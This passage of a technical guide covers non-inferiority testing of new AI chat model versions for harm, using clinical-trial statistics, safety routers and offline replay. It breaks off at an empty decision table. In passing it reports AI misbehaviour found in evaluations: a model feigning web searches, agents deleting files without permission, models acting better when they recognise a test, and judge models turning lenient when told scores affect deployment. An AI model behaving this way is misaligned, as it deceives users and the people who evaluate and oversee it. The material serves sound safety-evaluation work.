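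The FDA withdrew the limits in March 2020. The draft that replaced them, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), notes that no trial had found an increased risk of events such as heart attacks and that some had found a reduced risk. The agency's advisers preferred to base further trials on warning signs in a drug's own data. The draft instead asks for a minimum amount of exposure to the drug, including at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 600 with established cardiovascular disease. In some cases, a company may still have to collect enough adverse events to rule out a meaningful risk.

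This history is a fair argument against testing every product for a harm that never appears. The argument is weaker for model versions, because Li and colleagues found large increases in rule-breaking between versions of Grok and GPT.

### Absolute and relative margins

The running example's margin is 0.10 percentage points, which is 10% of the old version's 1% harm rate. If that rate changes, the absolute margin (0.10 percentage points) and the relative margin (10% of the rate) are no longer equal.

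| Old version's harm rate | Rise allowed by a margin of 0.10 points | Rise allowed by a margin of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% of the old rate | 0.02 points |
| 1% | 10% of the old rate | 0.10 points |
| 3% | 3.3% of the old rate | 0.30 points |

An absolute margin becomes lenient when harm is rarer than expected. This happens often in medicine. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* found that 63% of margins in recent heart trials were absolute, and that investigators had overestimated the control group's event rate for 56% of the outcomes where they stated an expected rate. A relative margin, by contrast, allows more additional victims when the old version is already harmful.

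The FDA tends to prefer ratios for uncommon outcomes such as heart attacks, because a drug's relative effect is often more stable than its absolute effect. As ordinary care for heart attacks improved, fewer patients on placebo died, and researchers could no longer expect streptokinase to save 2.1 in every 100 patients. Later trials of clot-dissolving drugs therefore used relative margins.

Investigators can also decide in advance how the margin will depend on the control group's event risk. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* calls such a rule a non-inferiority frontier. Quartagno, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*, apply one to a trial of HIV treatment in children. They set the margin at 10 percentage points if the control group's risk is at least 9%, 8 points if it is 5%, and 5 points if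 it is 1%.

A simple frontier for the chat product would be 0.10 points or a tenth of the old version's harm rate, whichever is smaller. This limits both the number of additional people harmed and the proportional increase in harm. The developer has to fix the rule before the test, and the analysis has to allow for uncertainty in the old version's rate.

### Rare harms need millions of users

With a relative margin, set as a fraction m of a small harm rate, the test needs about 21/m² harmed users in each group for 90% power. A 10% margin therefore requires about 2,100 in each group, however long it takes to find them. The FDA's first limit, a ratio of 1.8, was practical because a margin that wide requires far fewer events. To rule out that ratio, SUSTAIN-6, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, was planned to include at least 122 events in total.

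| Harm rate | Users per group, 10% margin | Users per group, 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 208,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 million | 233,000 |
| 0.01% | 21 million | 2.3 million |

These numbers leave out uncertainty in the old version's rate. Including it raises the number required for a 10% margin by about a tenth.

Some of the most serious harms are this rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the groups overlapped somewhat. OpenAI warned that these estimates could change significantly as its methods improved. The estimates cover people in sensitive situations, most of whom may have received good replies. If one in ten of the users with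 signs of suicidal planning received a harmful reply, the harm rate would be 0.015%, and a test with a 10% margin would need 14 million users per group.

Classifier errors greatly increase the required sample size when harm is this rare. Suppose the harm rate is 0.01%, and a classifier catches 80% of harmed users while wrongly flagging one unharmed user in a thousand. More than nine-tenths of the users it flags are false alarms, and the test would need about 355 million users per group. If human reviewers could remove all the false alarms, the test would need about 26 million per group, and the reviewers would have to check roughly 57,000 flagged users across both groups.

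Counting only the users who have sensitive conversations still leaves the test very large. If one in ten of them receives a harmful reply, the test needs 18,900 such users per group, but only 0.15% of all users have these conversations, so the developer must assign 12.6 million people to each group to find them. The number falls sharply only if the developer can identify people at risk before assignment, for instance from earlier conversations. If half of those people raised the subject again during the test, about 40,000 per group would be enough. In its 2008 rules, the FDA asked companies to include high-risk patients for a similar reason. But such a test deliberately exposes vulnerable people to a version whose safety is unproven, and it misses anyone whose first crisis comes during the test.

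Most products have too few users to test their rarest harms with a 10% margin. Their developers can accept a wider margin and state it openly, run the test for longer, or use other evidence. Even OpenAI, with ChatGPT's enormous traffic, says it doesn't rely only on measurements of real use for these conversations and also tests its models offline on difficult cases.

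## Estimate the effect of the version that answered

The main estimand for the invented chat product is defined as if server shortages never sent messages to another model and users never switched between the two versions. The second estimand, for the model's effect, is defined as if there were also no safety router. If these events happen during the test, the ITT comparison estimates neither effect. The developer then has to estimate how many users would have received a harmful reply if the assigned version had answered.

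Statisticians have four main methods for estimating this effect. All except the simplest, per-protocol analysis, can correct for a server shortage that moves messages between versions at random. None can recover how the new version would have answered the messages that a safety router sent to another version.

### Per-protocol analysis

A per-protocol analysis drops everyone who left their assigned version and compares the rest:

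P(harm | assigned new, stayed) − P(harm | assigned old, stayed).

Guidelines for non-inferiority trials have long recommended a per-protocol analysis alongside the intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis, on the assumption that the per-protocol analysis is the stricter of the two. But it is sound only if the people who stayed in one group are comparable with those who stayed in the other, once the investigators have adjusted for the variables they measured.

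That assumption probably failed in TOPPS, a trial in patients with blood cancers. Morgan and colleagues, two of whom worked on the trial, use it as their main example. The standard policy was to give patients a platelet transfusion whenever their platelet count fell below a threshold. The new policy was to give them one only if they showed signs of bleeding. The new policy would be acceptable if it raised the share of patients who had a bleed serious enough to count within 30 days by less than 15 percentage points.

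| Analysis | Extra patients with a bleed (points) | 90% interval | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITT | 8.4 | 1.7 to 15.2 | No |
| Per-protocol | 4.5 | −3.0 to 12.0 | Yes |

The per-protocol analysis dropped patients whose doctors had given them platelets against the policy. Among patients who bled, it dropped a much higher proportion in the new policy's group than in the standard group. This made the new policy look safer, and Morgan and colleagues think it probably explains why the two results differ. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2021), in *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis*, reviewed antibiotic trials and also concluded that ITT can be the stricter analysis.

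A safety router can produce the same error. In this example, 5% of users are at high risk. The old version would harm 10.5% of them and 0.5% of everyone else, or 1% of users overall. The new version would harm 20% more people in each group, so its true excess is 0.20 percentage points, twice the margin. A router moves 60% of the high-risk users to a fallback for the whole test, and the analyst drops those users.

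| Comparison | Old version | New version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on the assigned version | 1.00% | 1.20% | +0.20 |
| Per-protocol, router in the new group only | 1.00% | 0.85% | −0.15 |
| Per-protocol, same router in both groups | 0.71% | 0.85% | +0.14 |

If only one group has the router, the more harmful version appears safer than the old one. Using the same router in both groups makes the comparison fair, but the result applies to a population with fewer high-risk users.

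Even a random fault can cause this bias if it affects only one group. If a server shortage moves 2% of the new group's messages, someone who sends five messages has a 90% chance of getting every reply from the new version, while someone who sends 200 has a chance of about 2%. Dropping everyone with a moved message removes nearly all the heavy users from the new group and none from the old one. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in an imagined test of a product video in a shopping app. Some phones in the treatment group fail to download the file that enables the video, but the control group has nothing to download. Users whose downloads succeed may have better connections and also buy more, so dropping the failed downloads would bias the comparison.

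### Weight the users who stayed

Inverse probability weighting also leaves out the people who departed, but it gives extra weight to similar people who stayed. If only 40% of high-risk users stay, each of them counts 2.5 times, to represent themselves and the 1.5 users like them who left. The estimated harm rate in a group of n users is

(1/n) × Σ CᵢYᵢ/qᵢ,

where Cᵢ is 1 if user i stayed and 0 if not, Yᵢ is 1 if the user received a harmful reply, and qᵢ is the estimated probability that a user like this one would stay. The analyst estimates qᵢ separately in each group from what was known about the users.

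In the illustration, this restores the new version's harm rate to 1.20% and the excess to 0.20 points. The estimate is noisier, however, because fewer people represent the high-risk users. The variance of the new group's rate rises to about 1.7 times what it would be if everyone had stayed.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, "no unmeasured confounding", is that among users with the same recorded characteristics, those who stayed have the same risk as those who left. The second, "positivity", is that every kind of user has some chance of staying, because the method can't reweight a group in which no one stayed.

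Dodd, Carpenter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing efficacy in non-inferiority trials with non-adherence to interventions*, tested weighting in simulations based on REMoxTB, a tuberculosis trial that compared four-month treatments with the standard six months. The real trial did not show that either shorter treatment was non-inferior, in its per-protocol or modified ITT analysis, but 8% to 11% of each group had not adhered. To see how much that could matter, Dodd and colleagues simulated 2,000 trials of 1,280 patients for each pattern of adherence, with a margin of 6 points. To count false passes, they made the new treatment exactly 6 points worse, so a valid test would pass it 2.5% of the time.

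| Adherence to the new treatment | ITT passes | Per-protocol passes | Weighting passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than in the control group | 6.5% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Worse than in the control group | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The per-protocol analysis dropped patients who took less than 80% of their doses. Missing doses made treatment more likely to fail, so better adherence to the new treatment hid part of its inferiority. The ITT and per-protocol analyses were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, as Mo and colleagues had also seen in their simulations. An investigator who ran both analyses and found that they agreed would have been falsely reassured.

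Worse adherence also made it harder for a good treatment to pass. When the two treatments were equally effective, the new one passed 73% of the time with ITT and 83% of the time with weighting.

Dodd and colleagues also tried a doubly robust estimator, which adds a prediction Ŷᵢ of each person's outcome had they adhered:

(1/n) × Σ [CᵢYᵢ/qᵢ − (Cᵢ − qᵢ)Ŷᵢ/qᵢ].

The estimate is sound if either the model for staying or the model for the outcome is right. It performed about as well as weighting. Leaving HIV status, the strongest of three background risk factors, out of the analysis slightly biased both methods in some scenarios, but the false-pass rate stayed between 1.9% and 3.1%.

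Weighting can also change the size of an estimate in a real trial. *Statistical Methods for Handling Non-adherence to Interventions in Randomised Non-inferiority Trials* (Dodd, 2025) used weighting and two related methods to estimate the results of Study 31/A5349, another tuberculosis trial, as if every patient had adhered. The estimated differences in favour of the standard treatment became roughly 1.9 and 1.7 times as large for the two new treatments, but the conclusions about non-inferiority did not change.

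People can leave a treatment at any time, so the weights may have to change during the trial. Morgan and colleagues re-analysed TOPPS day by day. They excluded each patient's data after the first departure from the policy and based the weights partly on whether the patient had already bled. The weighted estimate was 0.7 extra days with bleeding under the new policy (95% interval 0.2 to 1.1), compared with 0.6 in the ITT analysis and 0.4 in the per-protocol analysis. A developer could do the same message by message, using the conversation so far to predict whether the next reply will come from the assigned version.

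This should work well for a server shortage, because the developer knows when the servers were full, and a shortage at a given time affects requests regardless of their content. If shortages are worse at busy hours, the developer can include the time of day in the weights.

A safety router is a much harder case than missing HIV status because it selects messages by how dangerous they are. Suppose that in the illustration the router catches the worst-affected high-risk users, and that the new version harms only 6% of the high-risk users it misses. The weighted harm rate is then 0.87%, and the new version again looks safer than the old one. Knowing exactly how the router works doesn't help if it always moves messages that score above some threshold, because the new version then has no chance of answering those messages and the positivity assumption fails.

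### Divide by the gap in receipt

The instrumental-variable method keeps everyone in their assigned group. It takes the ITT effect and divides it by the gap in receipt, g, which is how much more often people in the new group received the new version than people in the old group did:

complier effect = ITT effect / g.

If 80% of the new group uses the new version and 10% of the old group switches to it, g is 0.7. Dividing an ITT effect of 0.05 points by g gives an effect of 0.071 points on compliers, the users who get answers from whichever version they are assigned. Users who would end up on the same version in either group contribute nothing to the ITT effect, and dividing by g removes them from the average.

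The method needs no assumption that leavers resemble stayers, but it makes four others:

- Assignment changes which model answers.
- Assignment shares no causes with harm, which randomisation ensures.
- Nobody does the reverse of what they are assigned, using the new version only if assigned to the old one.
- Assignment affects harm only through the answering model. Statisticians call this the exclusion restriction.

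The division also changes the non-inferiority test. Let D be the observed difference in harm rates and SE its standard error. Dividing D by g divides the standard error by g too, so the version passes if

(D + 1.96 SE)/g < M.

Multiplying both sides by g gives

D + 1.96 SE < g × M.

Testing the complier effect against the margin is therefore the same as testing the ITT effect against the margin multiplied by g. This treats g as known, but its standard error is only about 0.001 with 208,000 users per group. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so it increases by a factor of 1/g².

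| Gap in receipt g | Limit on the ITT effect (points) | Users per group for 90% power | An equally safe version passes with 208,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 208,000 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 257,000 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 424,000 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 832,000 | 37% |

At a gap of 0.7, the developer needs about twice as many users, but a version whose effect on compliers equals the margin passes only 2.5% of the time. The uncorrected ITT test, with 208,000 users per group, would pass it 16% of the time.

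In the server shortage described earlier, the new version wrote 81% of its group's replies. Dividing the ITT effect of 0.097 points by 0.81 recovers the true excess of 0.12 points. This works because the shortage and the switching in the example were both unrelated to the content of the messages.

In the notation used earlier, d(x) is the new version's extra harm on messages of type x, and a(x) is the gap between the groups in how often it answers them. Measured by messages, g is the mean of a, so

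ITT effect / g = mean(a × d)/mean(a) = mean(d) + covariance(a, d)/mean(a).

The method estimates the model's effect, mean(d), only if the covariance is zero. Otherwise it estimates an average that gives the most weight to the messages the new version was least often prevented from answering.

Dodd, Fielding and colleagues, in *Statistical methods for non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, searched for papers up to the end of 2020 that adjusted a non-inferiority trial for non-adherence. They found only 26 such analyses, nine of which used instrumental variables. They argue that the complier effect is the natural target, because including people who would not adhere to both treatments may push the estimate towards non-inferiority. This argument is much weaker when a safety router causes the non-adherence, because the messages that stay with the assigned version are then the least dangerous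 ones, and analysing only them can also push the estimate towards non-inferiority.

If users leave their assigned version for a third model, the ITT effect mixes the new version's effect with the third model's, and one number is not enough to estimate both. Trials of two drugs have the same problem when patients stop taking either one. One solution is to find a characteristic, recorded at the start, that predicts adherence differently in the two groups. Gillespie, Farewell and colleagues (2017), in *The use of randomisation-based efficacy estimators in non-inferiority trials*, looked for such characteristics in two trials. They found none in a trial of dosing schedules for ulcerative colitis. They found two in a trial of two drugs for breast cancer that had spread to the bones, but the resulting confidence interval was too wide to show non-inferiority at any margin they could have justified.

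This solution worked no better for Morgan and colleagues. In TOPPS, the estimated effect ranged from 1.2 fewer days of bleeding to 3.9 more, depending on which characteristic they used, and one interval ran from −15.9 to 15.9 days. A Bayesian version that takes the standard treatment's effect from earlier evidence worked better. In their simulations, it was nearly unbiased when the earlier estimate was right but could be badly biased when it was wrong.

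A developer can usually avoid the problem by using the same router and fallback for both groups, so that the third model's replies cancel out when the groups are compared.

### Triggered analysis

A developer who logs what both routers would do with every message can limit the comparison to messages that both would leave with the assigned version. In a clinical trial, by contrast, nobody can tell which patients on the old drug would have stopped taking the new one.

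Online experimenters call this triggered analysis. *Zero to Hero*, by Airbnb researchers, explains how the terms of triggered analysis match those of the trial literature. When the control group has no access to the change under test, the triggered users are the compliers, and the effect on them is the complier effect. The assumption that the change cannot affect anyone else is the exclusion restriction.

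Its main advantage is precision. The analyst estimates the effect on triggered users and multiplies it by the share of users who trigger, which gives the overall ITT effect without the noise from users who don't trigger. If 5% of users trigger, the variance falls by a factor of about 20. The gain is smaller in a chat product, where the assigned version answers most messages. Still, if half the harmed users in each group received their harmful reply from the fallback, leaving out the fallback's replies would halve the harm rate and reduce the required sample from 208,000 users per group to about 104,000.

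The selection does not bias the comparison when it depends only on what happened before the assigned version could act. Wong and colleagues therefore place the trigger just before the treatment. In their video test, the trigger is the user's arrival at the product page, and they keep everyone who arrives, including users whose phones failed to download the file. In a chat product, the equivalent is the user's first message. The developer can keep the users whose first message neither router would have rerouted, and count all the harmful replies they later receive, whichever model wrote them.

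Later messages depend on the version's earlier replies. If the new version responds badly to a complaint about work, that might lead the user to write about suicide, and both routers would send that message to the fallback. With the old version, the same user might have gone on to talk about changing jobs. An analyst who drops rerouted messages would then drop the new version's worst consequence, with no matching message to drop from the old version's group. Running both routers can't fix this, because they can only be run on the conversation that took place.

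Counting harm only in the first reply avoids the problem but requires far more users. If each user receives 50 replies and the risk is the same for each reply, the first reply harms about 0.02% of users. With a 10% margin, the test would need over 10 million users per group.

The developer can check for this problem by comparing how many users the fallback answered in each group. *Zero to Hero* warns that complicated triggers often produce a sample ratio mismatch, where the groups contain different numbers of triggered users. If the fallback answers about 8,300 users in each group of 208,000, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 250. A larger gap would mean that the versions' replies, or their routers, had changed who was rerouted. Equal counts are weaker evidence that they had not, because the versions could cause different users to be rerouted in equal numbers.

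Sometimes the developer can observe the trigger in only one group, for example when the new router has to read the new version's replies. *Zero to Hero* offers a partial solution. The analyst reweights the control group to resemble the untriggered users in the treatment group. These two groups should then have the same outcomes on average, so any difference between them is noise that the analyst can use to make the ITT estimate less noisy. In one real experiment, this cut the variance by a factor of 60. For model versions, the method works only if the fallback is the old version, because a new-group user who gets every reply from the fallback has then received the same model as the control group.

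### When assignment acts through another model's replies

The exclusion restriction is doubtful for conversations because a fallback model reads what the assigned version wrote before it. If the new version has agreed for ten replies that a user's neighbours are spying on them, the fallback answers the eleventh message with those replies in its context. The same fallback model therefore continues different conversations in the two groups. Stored memories can also carry the assigned version's influence into later conversations. The clearest violation occurs in Anthropic's API when a classifier stops Fable partway through a reply and the fallback continues from the text already on the screen.

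The ITT comparison correctly counts this harm as an effect of assignment, but a triggered analysis that leaves out the fallback's replies misses it. For example, suppose the new version adds 0.08 points of harm through its own replies and another 0.04 through what it leads the fallback to write. The true effect of assigning users to the new version is 0.12 points, which is over the margin. The triggered analysis measures only 0.08, so the new version is more likely to pass.

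When a conversation switches versions partway through, the analyst also has to decide who counts as having received the new version. Morgan and colleagues point out that in TOPPS, a patient whose doctors followed the policy for 28 of 30 platelet counts would still get some benefit from it. If the analyst counted that patient as untreated, the exclusion restriction would fail.

The same choice can badly distort a test of model versions. In the earlier example of a router that moves 2% of messages at random, only 36% of users get every reply from their assigned version. If the moved messages go to the same third model in both groups, a version with a true excess of 0.10 points has an ITT effect of 0.098. Dividing by 0.36 would give 0.27 points, nearly three times the true excess, because the other 64% of users also received almost all their replies from the assigned version. Dividing by 0.98,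 the share of messages the assigned version answered, gives the correct 0.10 points.

Counting the messages each version answered does not account for timing. If a harmful reply from the new version makes a user switch to the old one, and the old version then builds on that reply, the second harm is logged under the old version. A user who leaves early may also receive few replies from the new version but be badly affected by them.

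The developer can test part of the assumption by comparing the fallback's replies between the groups. The harm rates should match for the first message of a user's first conversation, because there is no earlier reply to carry over. If they match there but differ later, the assigned version has probably influenced the fallback or changed which messages reached it. Suppose that 4% of users in each group get a fallback reply and that 2% of those users are harmed by one. With 208,000 users per group, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±0.43 percentage points around the estimate. Spread over all users, that is ±0.017 points, about a sixth of the margin, so the test could rule out only a large influence.

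### Why no correction recovers the rerouted messages

In the targeted example, where the router catches 80% of the sensitive messages, the true excess is 0.15 points but the ITT effect is 0.03. The assigned version answers 96% of messages, so the complier effect is 0.03/0.96, or 0.031 points. Testing the complier effect against the margin lowers the limit on the ITT effect from 0.10 to 0.096 points. With 208,000 users per group, the unacceptable version's chance of passing falls only from 62% to 57%.

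The correction achieves so little because the complier effect is an average over the messages that the assigned version answered. Nearly all of those were ordinary messages, on which the new version was no worse. The caught messages would have added the other 0.12 points, but they have no weight in the average because a(x) is zero for them. A triggered analysis also leaves them out.

Weighting appears to do better, but it relies on an assumption that the experiment can't test. The new version still answers a fifth of the sensitive messages, so the analyst could count each of those five times and get an estimate of 0.15 points, the correct answer. To do this, the analyst would need another way to recognise the sensitive messages that the router missed, and would have to assume that they were as dangerous as the ones it caught. If the new version did no extra harm on the caught messages, the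 true excess would be 0.03 points. If it did three times as much extra harm on each caught message as on each missed one, the true excess would be 0.39 points. The data would be the same in all three cases, because the experiment contains none of the new version's replies to the caught messages.

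## Test the rerouted messages offline and write the release rule

A developer can have both versions answer the rerouted messages offline, outside the experiment, and grade the replies without showing them to anyone. The user still gets the fallback model's reply.

### Shadow testing and replay

In a shadow test, the developer copies live messages to the candidate model as they arrive. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses. The model runs alongside the existing workflow, and staff record its outputs but don't act on them. In a replay, the candidate writes the next reply to a stored conversation. In *PEAR*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define both as stages in testing changes to a shopping search engine. A shadow test has the advantage of using current conditions, such as today's search results. A replay uses fixed messages,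 so every candidate is tested on the same cases.

For rerouted messages, either method can follow the same steps:

1. Use the exposure log to find the messages that the routers moved off the assigned version in both groups, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Have the old and new versions each write the next reply. Turn off the safety classifiers and simulate any tools, so that neither model can send a real email or delete a real file.
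3. Remove the version names and have the same graders judge both replies.
4. Multiply the difference in harm by the share of traffic that the routers moved, and add the result to the live difference.

If s is that share, and h_new and h_old are the shares of replayed messages that get a harmful reply from each version, the estimate of the model's effect is

live difference + s × (h_new − h_old).

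The developer can replay messages from earlier weeks before the A/B test begins. *CARE* (2026) uses this order for customer-service agents. Each candidate goes through two offline stages before it is compared online with the current version.

### How well replays have predicted real use

The most detailed test of replay is in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models. The researchers replayed each older model's conversations with a newer one, used automated graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the results with the newer model's real traffic after release.

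When the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, they were right in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better on the study's main measure than assuming that nothing would change.

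OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The margin in the running example allows a rise of only a tenth, so a replay this inaccurate couldn't replace the live test. Some errors were also large for harms that a safety router might target. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 10.6 replies per 100,000 that encouraged emotional reliance, but the real rate was 32.1.

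The worst error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer can run a similar check by replaying messages that the assigned version answered live and comparing the replayed and live harm rates.

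Shadow results can also mislead. *PEAR* reports shadow tests and final online experiments for two changes to a search engine. In the shadow test, a model of user behaviour predicted that the first change would raise orders by 46% and the second by 62%. In the final online experiments, orders per daily user rose by 2.7% with the first change and 2.2% with the second. The stages measured different things over different periods, so the sizes are not directly comparable, but the ranking of the two changes reversed.

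Anthropic ran about a dozen checks on Claude Mythos Preview in a 24-hour window before it let staff use the model widely as an agent. In one of these checks, a replay test, the model answered a week of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents. The checks found no reason to withhold the model, but its most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic concluded that it had not tested long sessions hard enough, partly because its automated auditor could not imitate them well.

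A replay can also compare two versions directly. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The targeted example, completed

In the targeted example, the router catches 80% of the sensitive messages, which is 4% of all messages. Suppose for simplicity that each user sends one message. The router then reroutes 8,320 messages in each group of 208,000 users.

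The developer runs all 16,640 rerouted messages through both versions. Suppose the old version gives a harmful reply to 10% of them and the new version to 13%, an excess of 3 percentage points.

| Messages | Share of traffic | Excess harm per message (points) | Contribution to the total (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, caught by the router | 4% | 3 | 0.12 | Replay |
| Sensitive, missed by the router | 1% | 3 | 0.03 | Live test |
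| Ordinary | 95% | 0 | 0 | Live test |
| All | 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 | Both |

The replay adds 0.12 points to the 0.03 seen live, which gives the true excess of 0.15. It adds little noise because it concentrates on the rerouted messages and gets a reply from both versions to each one. The standard error of the live difference is 0.031 points, and that of the replay's contribution is about 0.014 if the two versions' replies are independent. The combined standard error is then √(0.031² + 0.014²), or 0.034, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.22 points.

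If the developer tests this total against the 0.10-point margin, the unacceptable version passes about once in 3,400 tests, compared with 62% of the time on the live result alone. An equally safe version passes about 85% of the time, slightly less than the planned 90%.

The interval covers only chance error. Even if the replay had overstated the excess by a factor of 1.5, the true excess would be 2 points per rerouted message and 0.11 points overall, still above the margin. A replay error of typical size matters less here than in a forecast for the whole product, because it affects only part of the total.

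### What a replay can get wrong

A replay usually covers one reply, but the rest of the conversation would have been different if the new version had written that reply. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary trials that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But those forecasts were for ordinary traffic, and the problem is worse when a fallback lasts for the rest of a conversation. If four replies from the fallback model have calmed the user down, the fifth message is easier to handle than it would have been if the new version had written those replies, so the replay would understate the new version's harm.

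Anthropic found that the choice of starting conversation affects the result. It took coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or the older Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It stopped each session just before that point and had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive in both sets of sessions, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on which model had produced the session. A non-inferiority test depends on the size of the difference, so the developer should replay conversations from both groups and report the results for each group separately.

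Graders make mistakes offline too, and the wording of their instructions can affect their judgement. In *Context Over Content* (2026), researchers told three judge models that high safety scores would lead to wider deployment. All three mostly became more lenient, by as much as 9.8 percentage points in one case. A grader's instructions should therefore not mention the release. Some models also favour their own family. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave better scores to work it believed was by a Claude model, though Anthropic found very little of this bias in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It is safest to use a grader that is neither of the versions under test, and to have people read a sample of the replies.

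A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Replays seem to reduce this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of those from traditional evaluations. Replays that involve tools are harder to disguise. In a trial with coding agents, a judge model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, and at first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

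Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. It also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects that a safety router is meant to detect. *PEAR* could not use replay because of restrictions on access to data across regions, so it began with the shadow test.

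Suppose privacy rules allow the developer to replay only 60% of the rerouted messages in the targeted example. These add 0.072 points to the live result, for a total of 0.102. If the other 40% are as harmful as the replayed ones, the true excess is 0.15 points, and if they are twice as harmful, it is about 0.20. The developer should therefore report how many rerouted messages the replay left out and calculate the total under several assumptions about them.

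Replaying messages is also a poor way to find rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and with only 16,640 rerouted messages, the developer would detect far less. The developer can add rerouted messages from earlier months, but still needs adversarial testing to find the rarest failures.

### PRECISION, a drug-safety trial that had to pass twice

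The PRECISION drug trial tested safety by non-inferiority despite very poor adherence. It compared the painkiller celecoxib with naproxen and ibuprofen in 24,081 people who had arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease. The FDA had asked for such a trial after a related drug, rofecoxib, left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues published the results in 2016 in *Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis*.

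The outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes. Celecoxib had to pass both an ITT analysis and an on-treatment analysis, which counted only events that occurred while patients were taking their assigned drug or soon after they stopped. The estimated hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events on the two drugs, could be no higher than 1.12. Its upper confidence limit could be no higher than 1.33 in the ITT analysis and 1.40 in the on-treatment analysis.

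| Celecoxib compared with | ITT hazard ratio (95% interval) | On-treatment hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) | 0.90 (0.71 to 1.15) |
| Ibuprofen | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) | 0.81 (0.65 to 1.02) |

Celecoxib passed every comparison, but 69% of the patients had stopped taking their assigned drug and 27% had left follow-up. Critics argued that this made the drugs look more alike. The investigators acknowledged that adherence was worse than in most heart trials, but replied that people often stop taking painkillers in trials and that the two analyses agreed.

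A rough calculation supports the investigators. Patients took their assigned drug for 20 months on average and were followed for 34, so they were taking it about 60% of the time. If the groups had equal risks once patients stopped, the highest ITT limit, 1.13, would correspond to about 1.22 while on the drug (0.13/0.6 is 0.22), which is still below 1.33. However, the calculation assumes that stopping was unrelated to a patient's risk. The on-treatment analysis also depends on who stopped, so its agreement with the ITT result isn't conclusive.

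Critics also objected to the doses. Prescribing rules limited most patients to 200 mg of celecoxib a day, while doctors could raise the doses of the other two drugs more freely. Earlier evidence of harm had come mainly from higher doses of celecoxib. The investigators replied that they had used approved doses, which is a fair defence if readers apply the result only to those doses.

### Spotify's rule for several tests

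A release rule may include several tests, such as one for all harmful replies, another for severe ones and a third for the total from the live test and the replay. Schultzberg and colleagues explain how Spotify combines tests into a single decision. It uses four kinds of measure:

- Success metrics, such as minutes of music played, should improve.
- Guardrail metrics, such as minutes of podcasts played, must pass a non-inferiority test.
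- Deterioration metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, must not get significantly worse. Every success and guardrail metric also belongs to this group.
- Quality metrics, such as a check for sample ratio mismatch, show whether the experiment itself worked.

Statisticians who run several tests usually require stronger evidence from each, because one may pass by luck. Spotify does this for success metrics, where one improvement is enough, but doesn't need to for guardrails, because every guardrail must pass. A version that is too harmful on one guardrail has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all of them is also at most 2.5%.

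However, a safe version has more chances to fail. With three independent tests at 90% power, it would pass all three only 73% of the time. To guarantee 90% overall, the developer can divide the 10% risk of failure by three and give each test 96.7% power. In the running example, this raises the number of users needed per group from 208,000 to about 285,000. Deterioration and quality tests need a similar allowance because they can also stop a safe version by chance.

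The guarantee no longer holds if the developer can choose which result counts. If passing either the ITT or the per-protocol analysis is enough for release, a version exactly at the margin on both could pass up to 5% of the time. The rule therefore has to specify in advance what happens when the results conflict.

### The decision table

The release rule for the chat product uses three results, each tested against the same margin. The first is the ITT comparison. The second is the answering-version result, which uses the estimators already described to correct the ITT comparison for temporary server shortages and switching. The third adds the replay of messages that the permanent safety router moved. In this table, "fail" means the upper confidence bound reached the margin.

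| ITT | Answering version | Live test plus replay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
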